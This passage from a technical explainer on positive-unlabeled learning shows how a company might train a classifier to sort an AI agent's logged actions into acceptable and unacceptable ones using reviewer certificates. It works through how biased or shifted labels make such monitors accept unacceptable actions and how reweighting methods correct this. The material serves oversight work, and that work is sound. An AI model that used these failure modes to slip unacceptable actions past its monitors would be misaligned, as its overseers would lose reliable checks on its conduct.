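Mansouri and Ben-David turn this construction into a measure they call the claw number. It is the largest number h for which there are arbitrarily large collections of items where the family can reject any h items and accept all the others. Intervals have a claw number of zero, because an interval can't reject only a middle item. Straight lines have a claw number of at least one. In the worst case, a learner needs about h/ε unlabeled items, and no family with a claw number of one or more is learnable from positives alone.

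### Reference data that only roughly match the population

The unlabeled sample often comes from a somewhat different population. Lee and colleagues mention medical studies that take confirmed cases from one hospital and unlabeled records from a whole country. They assume only that the reference data cover the real population to a known degree. If F(S) is the share of the population in a set S and D(S) is the share of the reference data in it, then for every S

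F(S) ≤ D(S)^(1/q) / σ,

where σ is between 0 and 1 and q is at least 1. If half of the reference data come from the right population and half are irrelevant, the condition holds with σ = 0.5 and q = 1. A kind of action that makes up 1 percent of the reference data can then make up at most 2 percent of the population. With q = 2, the limit would be 20 percent.

The minimal-acceptance rule is no longer enough. Lee and colleagues give an example with a single measurement and rules that accept everything on one side of a cut-off. The labeled positives are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the reference data from −2 to 2. The real population might run from −2 to 1, with everything above −1 acceptable, or from −1 to 2, with everything below 1 acceptable. The rule "accept above −1" is perfect in the first case, but in the second it accepts the entire population, a third of which is negative. "Accept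 below 1" is perfect in the second case and fails in the same way in the first, and the data cannot show which rule is right.

Their solution is to apply the rule repeatedly:

1. Find the rule that accepts all labeled positives and the fewest reference items.
2. Delete the reference items that it rejects.
3. Repeat with the remaining reference items, for 1/(σε)^q rounds in total.
4. Accept an item only if the rules from all rounds accept it.

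In the example, the first round might choose "accept above −1" and delete the reference items below −1. The second round would then choose "accept below 1". Together, the two rules accept only values from −1 to 1, which is correct in both cases, although no single rule in the family accepts only that range.

The procedure works because no round can delete more items than the round before it. After T rounds, the last deletion covers at most 1/T of the reference data. The true rule was also available in that round and would have deleted no more, so negatives that are still accepted make up at most 1/T of the reference data. Under the coverage assumption, this also gives a limit for the real population. But false rejections add up over the rounds, so each round has to be very accurate.

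As a result, the sample size grows as d/(σε)^(2q). For an error of 10 percent with σ = 0.5 and q = 1, the procedure takes 20 rounds and the factor multiplying d is 400. With q = 2, it takes 400 rounds and the factor is 160,000. Finding the best rule in each round may also be computationally infeasible. Lee and colleagues' faster version replaces the rules with polynomials that approximate them, but its running time typically still grows exponentially in 1/ε.

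The reference data must cover everything in the population, though it may also contain a lot that the population lacks. If a new version of an agent takes a kind of unacceptable action that never appears in the reference data, no values of σ and q satisfy the condition, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Labels that are not a random sample

Separability also makes biased labeling less harmful. Under SAR, where the chance of a label depends on an item's features, Mansouri and Ben-David prove a guarantee for the same minimal-acceptance rule. The learner doesn't need to know the propensity score e(x) or π. What matters is the weight ratio r, the smallest value of

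(a region's share of labeled positives) / (its share of all positives),

taken over the regions where two rules in the family disagree. The number of labeled positives needed rises from about d/ε to about d/(rε), which is nearly the best possible, and the number of unlabeled items stays the same.

Suppose richer features separate the classes in the log, and reviewers certify acceptable borderline actions at a fifth of the rate for routine ones. Borderline actions make up a third of the acceptable actions but only 9 percent of the certified ones. Dividing the second share by the first gives r = 0.27, so the company needs nearly four times as many certificates, but it still reaches the right rule. For the database repairs, r is zero and there is no guarantee. When classes overlap, extra labels do not remove the bias, and the practical corrections for SAR need information about how reviewers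 choose which actions to certify.

Labeled positives may also include items that never occur in the population, for instance if a company uses approvals from another firm's agent. Mansouri and Ben-David call this positive covariate shift. It can make learning far harder, even though every label is still correct. A classifier that is perfect for the company's own actions may reject some of the other firm's approved actions, and the minimal-acceptance rule would then discard it.

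They construct a family with a VC dimension of only one for which the total number of samples must grow as the square root of the number of distinct items. With a million distinct items, their bound implies that about 680 samples are too few to guarantee an error below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

Learning becomes possible again if items within a fixed distance of each other always have the same label. The algorithm divides the feature space into small boxes, drops every labeled positive whose box contains no unlabeled item, and applies the minimal-acceptance rule to the rest. But the number of unlabeled items it needs grows with the number of boxes. For features scaled from 0 to 1 and a distance of 0.1, two features give 200 boxes and ten features give 10¹⁵.

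### When no rule is perfect

If no rule in the family separates the classes but π is known, learning is still possible under SCAR. Coming within ε of the best rule's error takes about d/ε² samples of each kind, so halving ε takes about four times the data instead of twice.

If π is unknown, the best general guarantee for the log is still an error of at most nine times the lowest achievable. Mansouri and Ben-David's proof that no method can improve on this factor uses only one kind of item. Suppose every action is borderline, and either 90 percent or 10 percent of them are acceptable. The certified and unlabeled actions are all borderline in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which case it faces. Accepting borderline actions is wrong 90 percent of the time in the second case, and rejecting them is wrong 90 percent of the time in the first. The best rule is wrong only 10 percent of the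 time in either case, but knowing this would not help the learner choose.

To reach the guarantee, they choose the rule that minimizes

(share of unlabeled items accepted) + γ × (share of labeled positives rejected).

Setting γ = 2π gives the usual PU risk, apart from a constant, and setting γ = 1 gives the guarantee that does not require π. In the two-sample version of the log, with only the two groups as features, γ = 1 gives the following values:

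| Rule | Unlabeled accepted | Labeled rejected | Total | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept routine actions only | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.933 | 30% |
| Accept everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

The learner accepts only routine actions, and all its errors are false rejections. Its error rate is three times the lowest achievable, which is within the factor of nine.

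Even a rough estimate of π improves the guarantee greatly. With γ set to twice the estimate, the factor falls from nine to about 1.1 if the estimate is 0.95, and to about 1.3 if it is 0.8. These factors give both kinds of error equal weight, so caution is still needed when false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

Liu and colleagues offer another method that avoids π. The user sets a target for recall, the share of positives that the rule should accept. The learner then picks the rule that accepts the fewest unlabeled items among those that accept at least that share of the labeled positives. For a given recall, the number of accepted positives is fixed, so accepting fewer items means fewer false acceptances. With enough data, recall comes close to the target, and precision comes close to the best that the family of rules allows at that recall.

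With a target of two thirds, the method accepts only routine actions in the log and makes no false acceptances. With a target of 100 percent, it accepts everything. The method suits a team that can say how many acceptable actions it is willing to reject. However, it doesn't show how many false acceptances remain, and Liu and colleagues concede that choosing a good target is difficult.

### Choosing which items to check

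In the settings described so far, the learner does not control which items are labeled. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* lets the learner query particular items, but a query returns a label only if the item is positive, and then only with probability ω. An item that remains unlabeled after a query may therefore be either positive or negative.

When π is known, the algorithm first discards rules that accept noticeably more than a share π of an unlabeled sample. It then asks only about items on which the remaining rules disagree. A positive answer eliminates every rule that rejects the item, and silence eliminates none. The number of requests grows roughly as

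θ² d ln(1/ε) / ω,

where θ measures how widely rules can disagree when they are all close to the true one. Asking about random items takes a number of requests that grows as 1/ε. Cutting the error from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would therefore take ten times as many random requests, but only about 1.5 times as many chosen ones.

When π is unknown, the algorithm finds it by a kind of binary search. If few requests get answers, there must be fewer positives than assumed, so the algorithm lowers its upper limit on π. The number of requests this search adds grows as 1/π² but doesn't depend on the target error, so it is small when most items are acceptable.

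The guarantee requires separable classes and features that never repeat exactly. If many actions in a log are identical and a request about one of them gets no answer, asking again brings no new information. Whether similar guarantees are possible for repeated items or overlapping classes is an open question.

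## How biased labeling misleads the classifier

Most PU methods assume that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives, but reviewers rarely work that way. They may certify easy cases first because those take less time, or they may skip the easy cases and spend their hours on doubtful ones. They may also see only the kinds of action that an earlier version of the agent took. The chance that an acceptable action gets a certificate then depends on its features. This chance is the propensity score:

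e(x) = p(s = 1 | x, y = 1)

SCAR requires e(x) to equal c everywhere. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) proposed a weaker assumption, SAR, which lets e(x) vary with the recorded features. They also named a harder case, "selected not at random", where labeling depends on how likely an item is to be positive, even among items with the same features.

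In many fields the positive class is the harmful or diseased one, but labeling bias arises in the same ways. A patient is diagnosed only after seeing a doctor, which depends on income and on how severe the symptoms are. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) note in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* that public blocklists mostly contain well-known types of attack. Old examples of spam differ from new ones because spammers adapt. Bekker and Davis describe a model of the preference for labeling easy cases, in which the chance of a label rises with the "probabilistic gap", p(y = 1 | x) − p(y = 0 | x). In the log, the gap is 1 for routine actions and 0.5 for borderline ones.

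### Two kinds of reviewer

Suppose reviewers still issue 1,800 certificates, all of them correct, but favor one group of actions. The table shows what happens if the company assumes SCAR and uses the highest raw score as c.

| Reviewers favor | Group | e(x) | Certificates | Raw score | Corrected score | True share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Routine | 0.10 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
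| Borderline | Borderline | 0.40 | 1,200 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Routine | Routine | 0.28 | 1,680 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Routine | Borderline | 0.04 | 120 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

When reviewers favor borderline actions, the classifier accepts all 4,000 of them, including the 1,000 unacceptable ones, and rejects all 6,000 routine actions. It is wrong about 7,000 of the 10,000 actions. Moving the cut-off can't fix this because borderline actions score higher than routine ones, so any cut-off that accepts routine actions also accepts borderline ones. Knowing π doesn't fix it either, because even with the true c of 0.2, the corrected scores would be 0.5 for routine actions and 1.5 for borderline ones.

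Training with a risk estimator fails in the same way. The table uses the true π of 0.9, weights a false acceptance five times as heavily as a false rejection, and applies nnPU's clipping at zero.

| Rule | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept routine actions only | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Accept borderline actions only | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Accept everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reject everything | 0.9 | 0.9 |

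The learner would choose to accept only borderline actions, which is the worst of the four rules.

When reviewers favor routine actions, the classifier accepts all routine actions and rejects all borderline ones. It makes no false acceptances, but it rejects 3,000 acceptable actions. If a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection, a classifier with perfect information would do the same, because borderline actions have a 75 percent chance of being acceptable and the required chance is 83 percent. The bias does harm only if the company could tolerate more risk.

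### What happens to the estimate of π

Certificates make up 18 percent of the log in both cases, so the estimate of π is 0.18 divided by the highest raw score. That gives 0.18/0.30 = 0.60 when reviewers favor borderline actions and 0.18/0.28 = 0.64 when they favor routine ones, compared with a true value of 0.90.

Choosing π from the low end of its range gives no protection against biased labels, although it is usually cautious under SCAR. Here the estimate of 0.60 implies 4,000 unacceptable actions, but the method places all of them among the routine actions, none of which is unacceptable.

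A smaller preference for borderline actions can push the estimate the other way. Suppose reviewers certify 18 percent of acceptable routine actions and 24 percent of acceptable borderline ones, issuing 1,080 and 720 certificates. Both groups then have a raw score of exactly 0.18, because the reviewers' extra attention to borderline cases offsets the smaller share of acceptable actions among them. The estimate of π is then 1, and the company would conclude that the log contains no unacceptable actions.

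The estimate of π can be correct even when the classifier ranks actions in the wrong order. If the two labeling rates are 16.7 and 26.7 percent, the raw scores are 0.167 and 0.2, which gives the correct π of 0.9. But the corrected scores are 0.83 for routine actions and 1 for borderline ones, so the ranking is still reversed.

### Three faults and their traces in the data

Labeling is uneven when every kind of acceptable action has some chance of a certificate but the chances differ, as in these examples. The data often don't reveal this, because a low propensity looks the same as a low share of positives. For example, the log with 600 and 1,200 certificates would look the same if reviewers had certified a random 30 percent of acceptable actions, and all of the borderline actions but only a third of the routine ones were acceptable.

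The company can sometimes detect the bias using outside knowledge. If it knows that all routine actions are acceptable, it can estimate c from that group. When reviewers strongly favor borderline actions, this gives c = 0.1 and π = 0.18/0.1 = 1.8, which is impossible because π cannot exceed 1. When reviewers favor routine actions (π = 0.64) or slightly favor borderline ones (π = 1), the bias goes undetected because these values of π are possible.

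A different problem arises when the labeled positives come from a different time or place than the positives the classifier will be used on. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, list drift over time, a change of setting and deliberate manipulation as causes of this mismatch. In their extreme case, the two sets of positives have no features in common, and learning is impossible without a further assumption, such as that the negatives stay the same.

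A company can partly detect this fault. Suppose its approvals come from an old audit, and a kind of action that makes up 10 percent of them is now only 1 percent of the log. The ratio argument then limits π to at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, which should look suspicious for an agent that mostly behaves well. If the company also kept an unlabeled sample from the time of the audit, it could compare that sample with the present log to see whether the agent's actions have changed, but not whether the acceptable or the unacceptable ones changed.

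The remaining fault is a region where acceptable actions occur but reviewers never certify any, like the 500 database repairs in the earlier example. Kumagai and colleagues, like most researchers who work with SAR, rule this out by assuming that e(x) is above zero wherever positives occur. The gap is easy to notice, because if reviewers certified one acceptable action in five at random, the chance of their missing all 500 repairs would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁸. But the log would have the same gap if every repair were unacceptable. Checking a few repairs by hand would usually show which explanation is right.

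### A statistical test of SCAR

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a test based on the fact that SCAR gives the labeled positives the same distribution of features as all positives. Since nobody knows which unlabeled items are positive, the test has to guess:

1. Train a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled items, and rank the unlabeled items by score.
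2. Combine the labeled items with the highest-ranked unlabeled ones until they make up a share π of the data. Treat this set as all the positives.
3. Measure how much the features of the labeled items differ from those of the presumed positives.
4. Erase the labels, assign new ones at random within the presumed positives at the rate SCAR implies, and measure the difference again. Repeat this 300 times.
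5. Reject SCAR if fewer than 5 percent of the random labelings give a difference at least as large as the real one.

If the presumed positives are exactly the true ones, the test wrongly rejects SCAR at most 5 percent of the time. Teisseyre and colleagues consider missing a violation of SCAR more serious than a false alarm, because methods built for SAR also work under SCAR, while SCAR methods can't represent uneven labeling. But a false alarm can lead to choosing a slower, less accurate method. On randomly labeled photographs, a typical SAR method was 72 percent accurate and took 26 seconds, while a SCAR method was 81 percent accurate and took 5 seconds.

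The test assumes that π is known, but users normally have only an estimate. The log shows how much relying on an estimate matters. The table gives the percentage of certified actions and of presumed positives that are borderline. The last column uses the value of π implied by the highest score.

| How reviewers choose | Certified | Presumed positives, true π | Presumed positives, estimated π |
|---|---|---|---|
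| At random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Strongly favor borderline | 67% | 44% | 67% |
| Strongly favor routine | 7% | 33% | 7% |
| Slightly favor borderline | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The test would easily detect both strong preferences if it used the true π, but it would detect neither if π were estimated from the same certificates, because the biased labels distort the estimate in just the way that makes the labels look random. Even with the true π, the test misses the slight preference for borderline actions, although that preference leads the company to accept all 1,000 unacceptable actions. Passing the test therefore shows only that random labeling could have produced similar data.

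Overestimating π causes false alarms instead. Teisseyre and colleagues found that it often pushed the false-alarm rate above 5 percent, because the presumed positives then include too many negatives. Elkan and Noto's mean-score estimate of 0.98 would make the test reject random labeling for the original log, even though its labels are random.

Teisseyre and colleagues labeled half of the positives in seven real datasets and repeated each test 500 times. They recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which they sum over the features. It compares one feature at a time, so it can miss a bias that appears only in combinations of features.

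The experiments used three kinds of labeling bias. In the first, the chance that a positive is labeled follows a logistic curve in a single feature, so it is 73 percent when the feature equals 1 and 27 percent when it equals −1. In the second, whose results are in the paper's 2024 preprint, the chance rises with the combination of features that best predicts the true class, so clear positives are more likely to be labeled. The third also favors clear positives but uses the tenth power of a logistic curve. The table omits this third kind and shows how often the test rejected SCAR on five of the datasets.

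| Dataset | Random labels | One-feature bias | Bias toward clear positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (Breast) | 0% | 24% | 95% |
| Breast cancer (Wdbc) | 0% | 91% | 20% |
| Banknotes | 4% | 100% | 46% |
| Image segments | 4% | 40% | 6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5% | 41% | 5% |

On the photographs, the test flagged labels biased toward clear positives no more often than it flagged random labels. On the image segments, doubling the strength of that bias raised the detection rate only to 30 percent. Reviewers who certify easy cases first would produce this kind of bias, so the test can miss a very common fault.

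### Measured damage

*PUe* reports an experiment that varies only how the labels are distributed among the positives. The positives are four kinds of vehicle in CIFAR-10, the negatives are animals, and 1,000 vehicles are labeled. The classifier is Dist-PU, a SCAR method that trains a network to keep its average prediction close to the known class prior. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall for 10,000 test images, 4,000 of them vehicles.

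| Labels on airplanes / cars / ships / trucks | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 91.9% | 405 | 405 |
| 10 / 10 / 30 / 50% | 90.8% | 325 | 595 |
| 8 / 86 / 2 / 4% | 86.7% | 490 | 830 |
| 72 / 15 / 10 / 3% | 84.5% | 755 | 800 |

Moderately uneven labeling mostly added false rejections, while heavy labeling of airplanes nearly doubled both kinds of error. Putting 86 percent of the labels on cars did less harm than putting 72 percent on airplanes, so the damage doesn't depend only on how uneven the labels are. A network that learns mainly from airplanes may also accept birds. All four results relied on the correct π, which a real user probably wouldn't know.

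A correction that assumes SCAR can be worse than no correction. Bekker and colleagues gave positives in eight datasets propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, and found that simply treating unlabeled items as negatives sometimes did better than two SCAR methods. They explain that a SCAR method is designed to accept a certain share of all items, so if it picks the wrong region, it makes false acceptances as well as false rejections. The simple approach tends to make only false rejections. When reviewers strongly favor borderline actions in the log, the uncorrected classifier rejects everything at a cut-off of 0.5. It makes 9,000 errors, compared with 7,000 after the correction, but all 9,000 are false rejections.

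Kumagai and colleagues tested how well methods rank items when positives are rare, using 25 to 100 labeled positives that came mostly from some of the positive classes. On CIFAR-10, nnPU had an average AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while treating unlabeled items as negatives gave 0.80. Biased labels can't fully explain nnPU's low score, because another method that also assumes SCAR but optimizes the ranking directly reached 0.86.

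*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* shows that bias also distorts estimates of the share of positives in the unlabeled data. One of its simulations has five subtypes of positives with 400 labeled examples each, but the unlabeled positives are split among the subtypes in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16. The rarest subtype makes up 1/5 of the labeled positives but only 1/31 of the unlabeled ones. If the subtypes were completely distinct, the smallest-ratio method would return (1/31)/(1/5), or 16 percent, of the true share. The estimate would be 8 percent if half of the unlabeled items were positive. On six real datasets with uneven labeling, five estimators that assume SCAR usually underestimated the share when it was large. One of them stayed close to the true share when it was below 10 percent.

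## Correcting for biased labeling

If reviewers certify one in ten acceptable routine actions, each certified action represents ten acceptable routine actions, nine of them uncertified. Bekker and colleagues use this idea to train on data where the propensity score e(x) is known. They include each labeled item twice, as a positive with weight 1/e(x) and as a negative with weight 1 − 1/e(x), which is zero or less. They include each unlabeled item once, as a negative with weight 1.

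The table applies these weights to the log in which reviewers strongly favor borderline actions.

| Group | Certificates | e(x) | Weight as positives | Weight as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 0.1 | 600/0.1 = 6,000 | 5,400 − 5,400 = 0 |
| Borderline | 1,200 | 0.4 | 1,200/0.4 = 3,000 | 2,800 − 1,800 = 1,000 |

The positive weights add up to 9,000, and both groups get the right number of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Under the SCAR assumption, the same certificates made the borderline group look entirely acceptable and the routine group mostly unacceptable.

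To see why this works in general, let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the losses from treating an item as a positive and as a negative. A positive carries a label with probability e and lacks one with probability 1 − e, so its average contribution is

e × [ℓ₊/e + (1 − 1/e)ℓ₋] + (1 − e)ℓ₋ = ℓ₊.

Negatives are never labeled, so they always contribute ℓ₋. The expected value of the weighted risk therefore equals the true risk. If e(x) is the same for every positive, the weighted risk reduces to the uPU risk. The method doesn't need a separate estimate of π, because the positive weights add up to the number of positives.

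### What a wrong propensity does

If the user supplies an estimate ê(x) instead of e(x), each positive counts on average as e(x)/ê(x) positives. Only the propensities of positives matter, since negatives are never labeled.

Underestimating a propensity is more dangerous than overestimating it. If reviewers certify 40 percent of acceptable borderline actions but the company believes they certify 30 percent, it will take the 1,200 certificates to represent 4,000 acceptable actions. The whole borderline group will then look safe, including its 1,000 unacceptable actions. An estimate of 50 percent would give 2,400 acceptable actions, which is too cautious.

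The same absolute error in a propensity estimate does more harm when the propensity is near zero. Lowering an estimate from 0.40 to 0.39 adds less than 3 percent to the count, but lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles it. Small propensities also add noise even when they are known exactly. If reviewers certified only 1 percent of routine actions, there would be about 60 certificates, each counting as 100 actions. Chance variation of eight certificates would change the count by about 800, nearly as many as all the unacceptable actions in the log. Bekker and colleagues' sampling bound doesn't account for this noise, since it depends on the largest loss and the number of items but not on the propensities.

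If a group's propensity is zero, as it is for the database repairs that reviewers never certify, the group has no labels to reweight, so the method treats all of it as negative.

### Why the labels cannot reveal the propensity

The labels determine only the product e(x) × p(y = 1 | x), so the borderline score of 0.3 fits 0.4 × 0.75 (the true combination), 0.3 × 1.0 and 0.6 × 0.5 equally well.

Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that infinitely many such pairs fit any PU dataset perfectly. One of them sets every propensity to 1 and treats all unlabeled items as negatives. They also prove that the assumptions that usually determine π under SCAR, such as irreducibility or an anchor set, don't determine an arbitrary e(x). In the log, knowing that all routine actions are acceptable fixes the routine propensity at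 0.1, but it doesn't determine how often reviewers certify acceptable borderline actions.

### Propensities that depend on only a few features

One way to correct for biased labeling is to assume that reviewers' choices depend only on certain known features. This is reasonable if reviewers never saw the other features or couldn't interpret them. Items with the same values for the known features then have the same propensity, so SCAR holds within each group of such items.

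Each group still needs its own anchor set. Suppose the log also records whether an action only reads data, and reviewers ignore this when choosing what to certify. If 500 borderline actions are read-only, all of them are acceptable, and about 200 are certified, the borderline propensity is about 200/500 = 0.4. Without this anchor set, the usual method would take the group's highest score, 0.3, as the propensity and classify every borderline action as acceptable.

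*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives a similar example. Any web page with a "buy" button is commercial, regardless of which tags were visible to the person who chose the pages to label.

Handling each group separately soon becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no features already define about a million groups. Bekker and colleagues therefore use SAR-EM, an expectation-maximization algorithm that fits one model f(x) of the class and another of the propensity:

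1. Start with a classifier that treats unlabeled items as negatives, and fit a first propensity model from its output.
2. Give each unlabeled item a probability of being positive, f(1 − e)/(1 − fe). Labeled items get a probability of 1.
3. Refit the classifier, counting each item as part positive and part negative according to these probabilities.
4. Refit the propensity model to predict which items carry labels, using only the chosen features and weighting each item by its probability of being positive.
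5. Repeat from step 2 until the fit and the propensities stop changing.

With the correct values for borderline actions, 0.75 and 0.4, step 2 gives 0.45/0.7 = 0.643, which is right because 1,800 of the 2,800 uncertified borderline actions are acceptable. The next round reproduces these values, so the algorithm stops, but it would also stop at 1.0 and 0.3. Bekker and Davis's earlier version shrinks the propensities slightly in every round to favor solutions in which some items are certainly positive. When positive means safe, this biases the algorithm toward accepting actions.

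Bekker and colleagues tested SAR-EM on eight datasets, adding as many as four artificial features that controlled the labeling. SAR-EM ranked items significantly better than two SCAR methods and a baseline that treated unlabeled items as negatives. The experiments gave SAR-EM the list of features that controlled the labeling, which a real user may not have.

They also describe its propensity estimates as very accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.1 on seven datasets. That threshold is too loose to show much, because the true propensities lay between 0.2 and 0.8, and guessing 0.5 for every item would give an error of at most 0.09. Many of the estimates had much lower errors than that.

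### Two conditions that determine the propensity

Gerych and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which the data determine e(x). The first is that the classes don't overlap. Every item that resembles a labeled one is then positive, and the score p(s = 1 | x) equals the propensity. Reviewers' preferences can take any form, as long as every kind of positive has some chance of being labeled.

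If the classes overlap, this method counts too many actions as acceptable. It would take 0.1 and 0.3 as the propensities in the log and count 6,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 acceptable actions.

The second set allows overlap but restricts the reviewers. It assumes that the propensity is proportional to the probability of being positive, e(x) = k × p(y = 1 | x), and that some kind of item is certain to be positive. The score is then k × p(y = 1 | x)², and its highest value is k, so

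p(y = 1 | x) = √(score / highest score).

If reviewers certified 20 percent of acceptable routine actions and 15 percent of acceptable borderline ones, the scores would be 0.2 and 0.1125, which the formula would correctly convert to 1 and 0.75. When reviewers strongly favor borderline actions, the formula gives 0.58 for routine actions and 1 for borderline ones, so the ranking is still reversed.

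The table shows the average absolute error in the estimated propensities on two datasets. Under "arbitrary" labeling, 20 groups of positives had random propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. "Proportional" labeling followed the second condition.

| Data and labeling | No-overlap method | Proportional method | SAR-EM | One constant propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, arbitrary | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
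| Photographs, proportional | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Yelp reviews, arbitrary | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Yelp reviews, proportional | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Each method did best when its own assumption about labeling held. Small errors in the propensity can still ruin a classifier, even though the no-overlap method looks safe in both cases. On census data to which Gerych and colleagues had added overlap, classifiers trained with the no-overlap method's estimates were wrong 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the proportional method. Classifying every item as positive would also be wrong about 75 percent of the time if a quarter of the items were positive, as they are in Bekker and colleagues' version of that dataset.

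### Two logistic curves

Another approach assumes a particular shape for both unknown functions. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) model the probability of being positive and the propensity as logistic curves with different coefficients. They prove that the product of the two curves determines both, but not which one is the propensity.

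That exception is serious. Suppose a feature x measures how familiar an action is. Acceptability follows a logistic curve in 2 + x, and the propensity follows a logistic curve in −2x because reviewers prefer unfamiliar actions. At x = 2, 98 percent of actions are acceptable and reviewers certify 2 percent of the acceptable ones. The labels would look the same if the curves were swapped, but then only 2 percent of actions at x = 2 would be acceptable and reviewers would certify 98 percent of those.

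To choose between the two, Furmańczyk and colleagues add up the absolute values of each curve's coefficients and assume that the class curve has the larger total. In the example, the totals are 2 + 1 = 3 for acceptability and 2 for the propensity, so the rule gives the right answer. But if familiarity were measured in units three times as large, the coefficients of x would triple, the totals would become 5 and 6, and the rule would give the wrong answer. Outside knowledge, such as a few checked actions, is a better guide.

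Their preferred algorithm, TM, alternates between fitting the class curve to weighted data and fitting the propensity curve to items that are probably positive. They compared it with SAR-EM and other methods on ten datasets. With propensities between 0.2 and 0.6, on eight datasets TM's probability estimates were the closest to those of a model trained on the true classes, and on five it had the highest accuracy. It also worked well on artificial data whose class curve was far from logistic.

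Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, fit the same model differently, using spies to help find the likely positives. They note that the model allows labeling to become less common as items become more clearly positive, which the proportional method excludes. The model could therefore describe reviewers who concentrate on doubtful cases. Their main guarantee covers how well the product of the fitted curves predicts labels. Swapping the curves doesn't change that product, so the guarantee doesn't establish which curve is which.

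### Weighting in deep networks

*PUe* (current version July 2026) combines propensity weights with nnPU and other deep-learning methods. It scales the labeled items' weights to add up to π, which the user must supply. If every propensity estimate is too low by the same factor, the scaling cancels the error. In a test on handwritten digits with uneven labels, nnPU was 87.8 percent accurate. Adding weights raised this to 91.0 percent without the scaling and 92.5 percent with it.

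The weak point is the estimate of the propensity e(x), which comes from a network trained to separate labeled items from unlabeled ones. That network estimates p(s = 1 | x), which equals the propensity only when the classes don't overlap. For the log, the network would ideally give 0.1 and 0.3, and the scaled weights would make both groups look 90 percent acceptable. A classifier trained with these weights couldn't distinguish the groups, although that is better than reversing their ranking.

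A penalty keeps the sum of the network's outputs equal to the number of labeled items. It is meant to stop the network from scoring labeled items 1 and all others 0, but those scores also add up to that number, so the penalty doesn't rule them out.

The table shows how the weights affected Dist-PU's errors in the earlier test on vehicles and animals, with the counts calculated the same way.

| Labels on airplanes / cars / ships / trucks | False acceptances, before → after | False rejections, before → after |
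|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 405 → 450 | 405 → 370 |
| 10 / 10 / 30 / 50% | 325 → 440 | 595 → 410 |
| 8 / 86 / 2 / 4% | 490 → 445 | 830 → 730 |
| 72 / 15 / 10 / 3% | 755 → 755 | 800 → 540 |

Accuracy rose in all three cases of uneven labeling, by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, but mostly because the classifier accepted more vehicles. False acceptances fell in only one case and rose by a third in another. If each false acceptance counted five times as much as a false rejection, the weighted classifier would be worse in the second row. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where the true propensities are unknown, the weights raised Dist-PU's accuracy only from 69.7 to 70.5 percent.

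### Settling for a ranking

Some methods only try to rank items correctly, without estimating e(x). PUSB, which Kato, Teshima and Honda proposed in 2019, assumes that items more likely to be positive are also more likely to be labeled. Under this assumption, an ordinary classifier trained to separate labeled from unlabeled items ranks them correctly, and if π is known, it can be used to set a cut-off.

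The assumption can hold even if reviewers slightly favor doubtful cases. In the log, it holds as long as they certify acceptable borderline actions less than 4/3 as often as acceptable routine ones, and above that ratio the order reverses. Hammoudeh and Lowd suspect that the assumption covers only small biases, and their own methods generally did better even on data designed for PUSB. Gerych and colleagues proved that a shared order isn't enough to recover the propensities.

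Kumagai and colleagues (2026) remove the need for a shared order by requiring each labeled item to come with a confidence r(x), the probability that an item with its features is positive. The propensity e(x) is then the score p(s = 1 | x) divided by r(x), so the weight 1/e(x) becomes r(x)/p(s = 1 | x). For the log, this gives the correct weights of 1/0.1 = 10 for routine actions and 0.75/0.3 = 2.5 for borderline ones.

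The confidence r(x) must describe the kind of action, not the particular action that was certified. A reviewer may be certain about a borderline action they have just approved, but r(x) should still be 0.75. If reviewers enter 1 every time, they bring back the assumption that the classes don't overlap.

Their method trains a classifier to maximize AUC by comparing the weighted positives with the whole population. Some comparisons pair two positives, but on average these add only a constant, so the method doesn't need π or c. The confidences can also be systematically too high or too low as long as their order is right, because with unlimited data the best ranking under this objective is the order of the confidences.

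The table gives average AUC for tests with 5,000 training items, of which 5 to 20 percent were positive. The confidences came from several human annotators in the last two rows and from a classifier in the others.

| Data | With confidences | All confidences set to 1 | AUC method assuming SCAR | PUSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.883 | 0.884 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.864 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.844 |
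| Diabetes records | 0.734 | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.723 |
| Photographs, human confidences | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.581 | 0.511 |
| Clothing, human confidences | 0.829 | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.824 |

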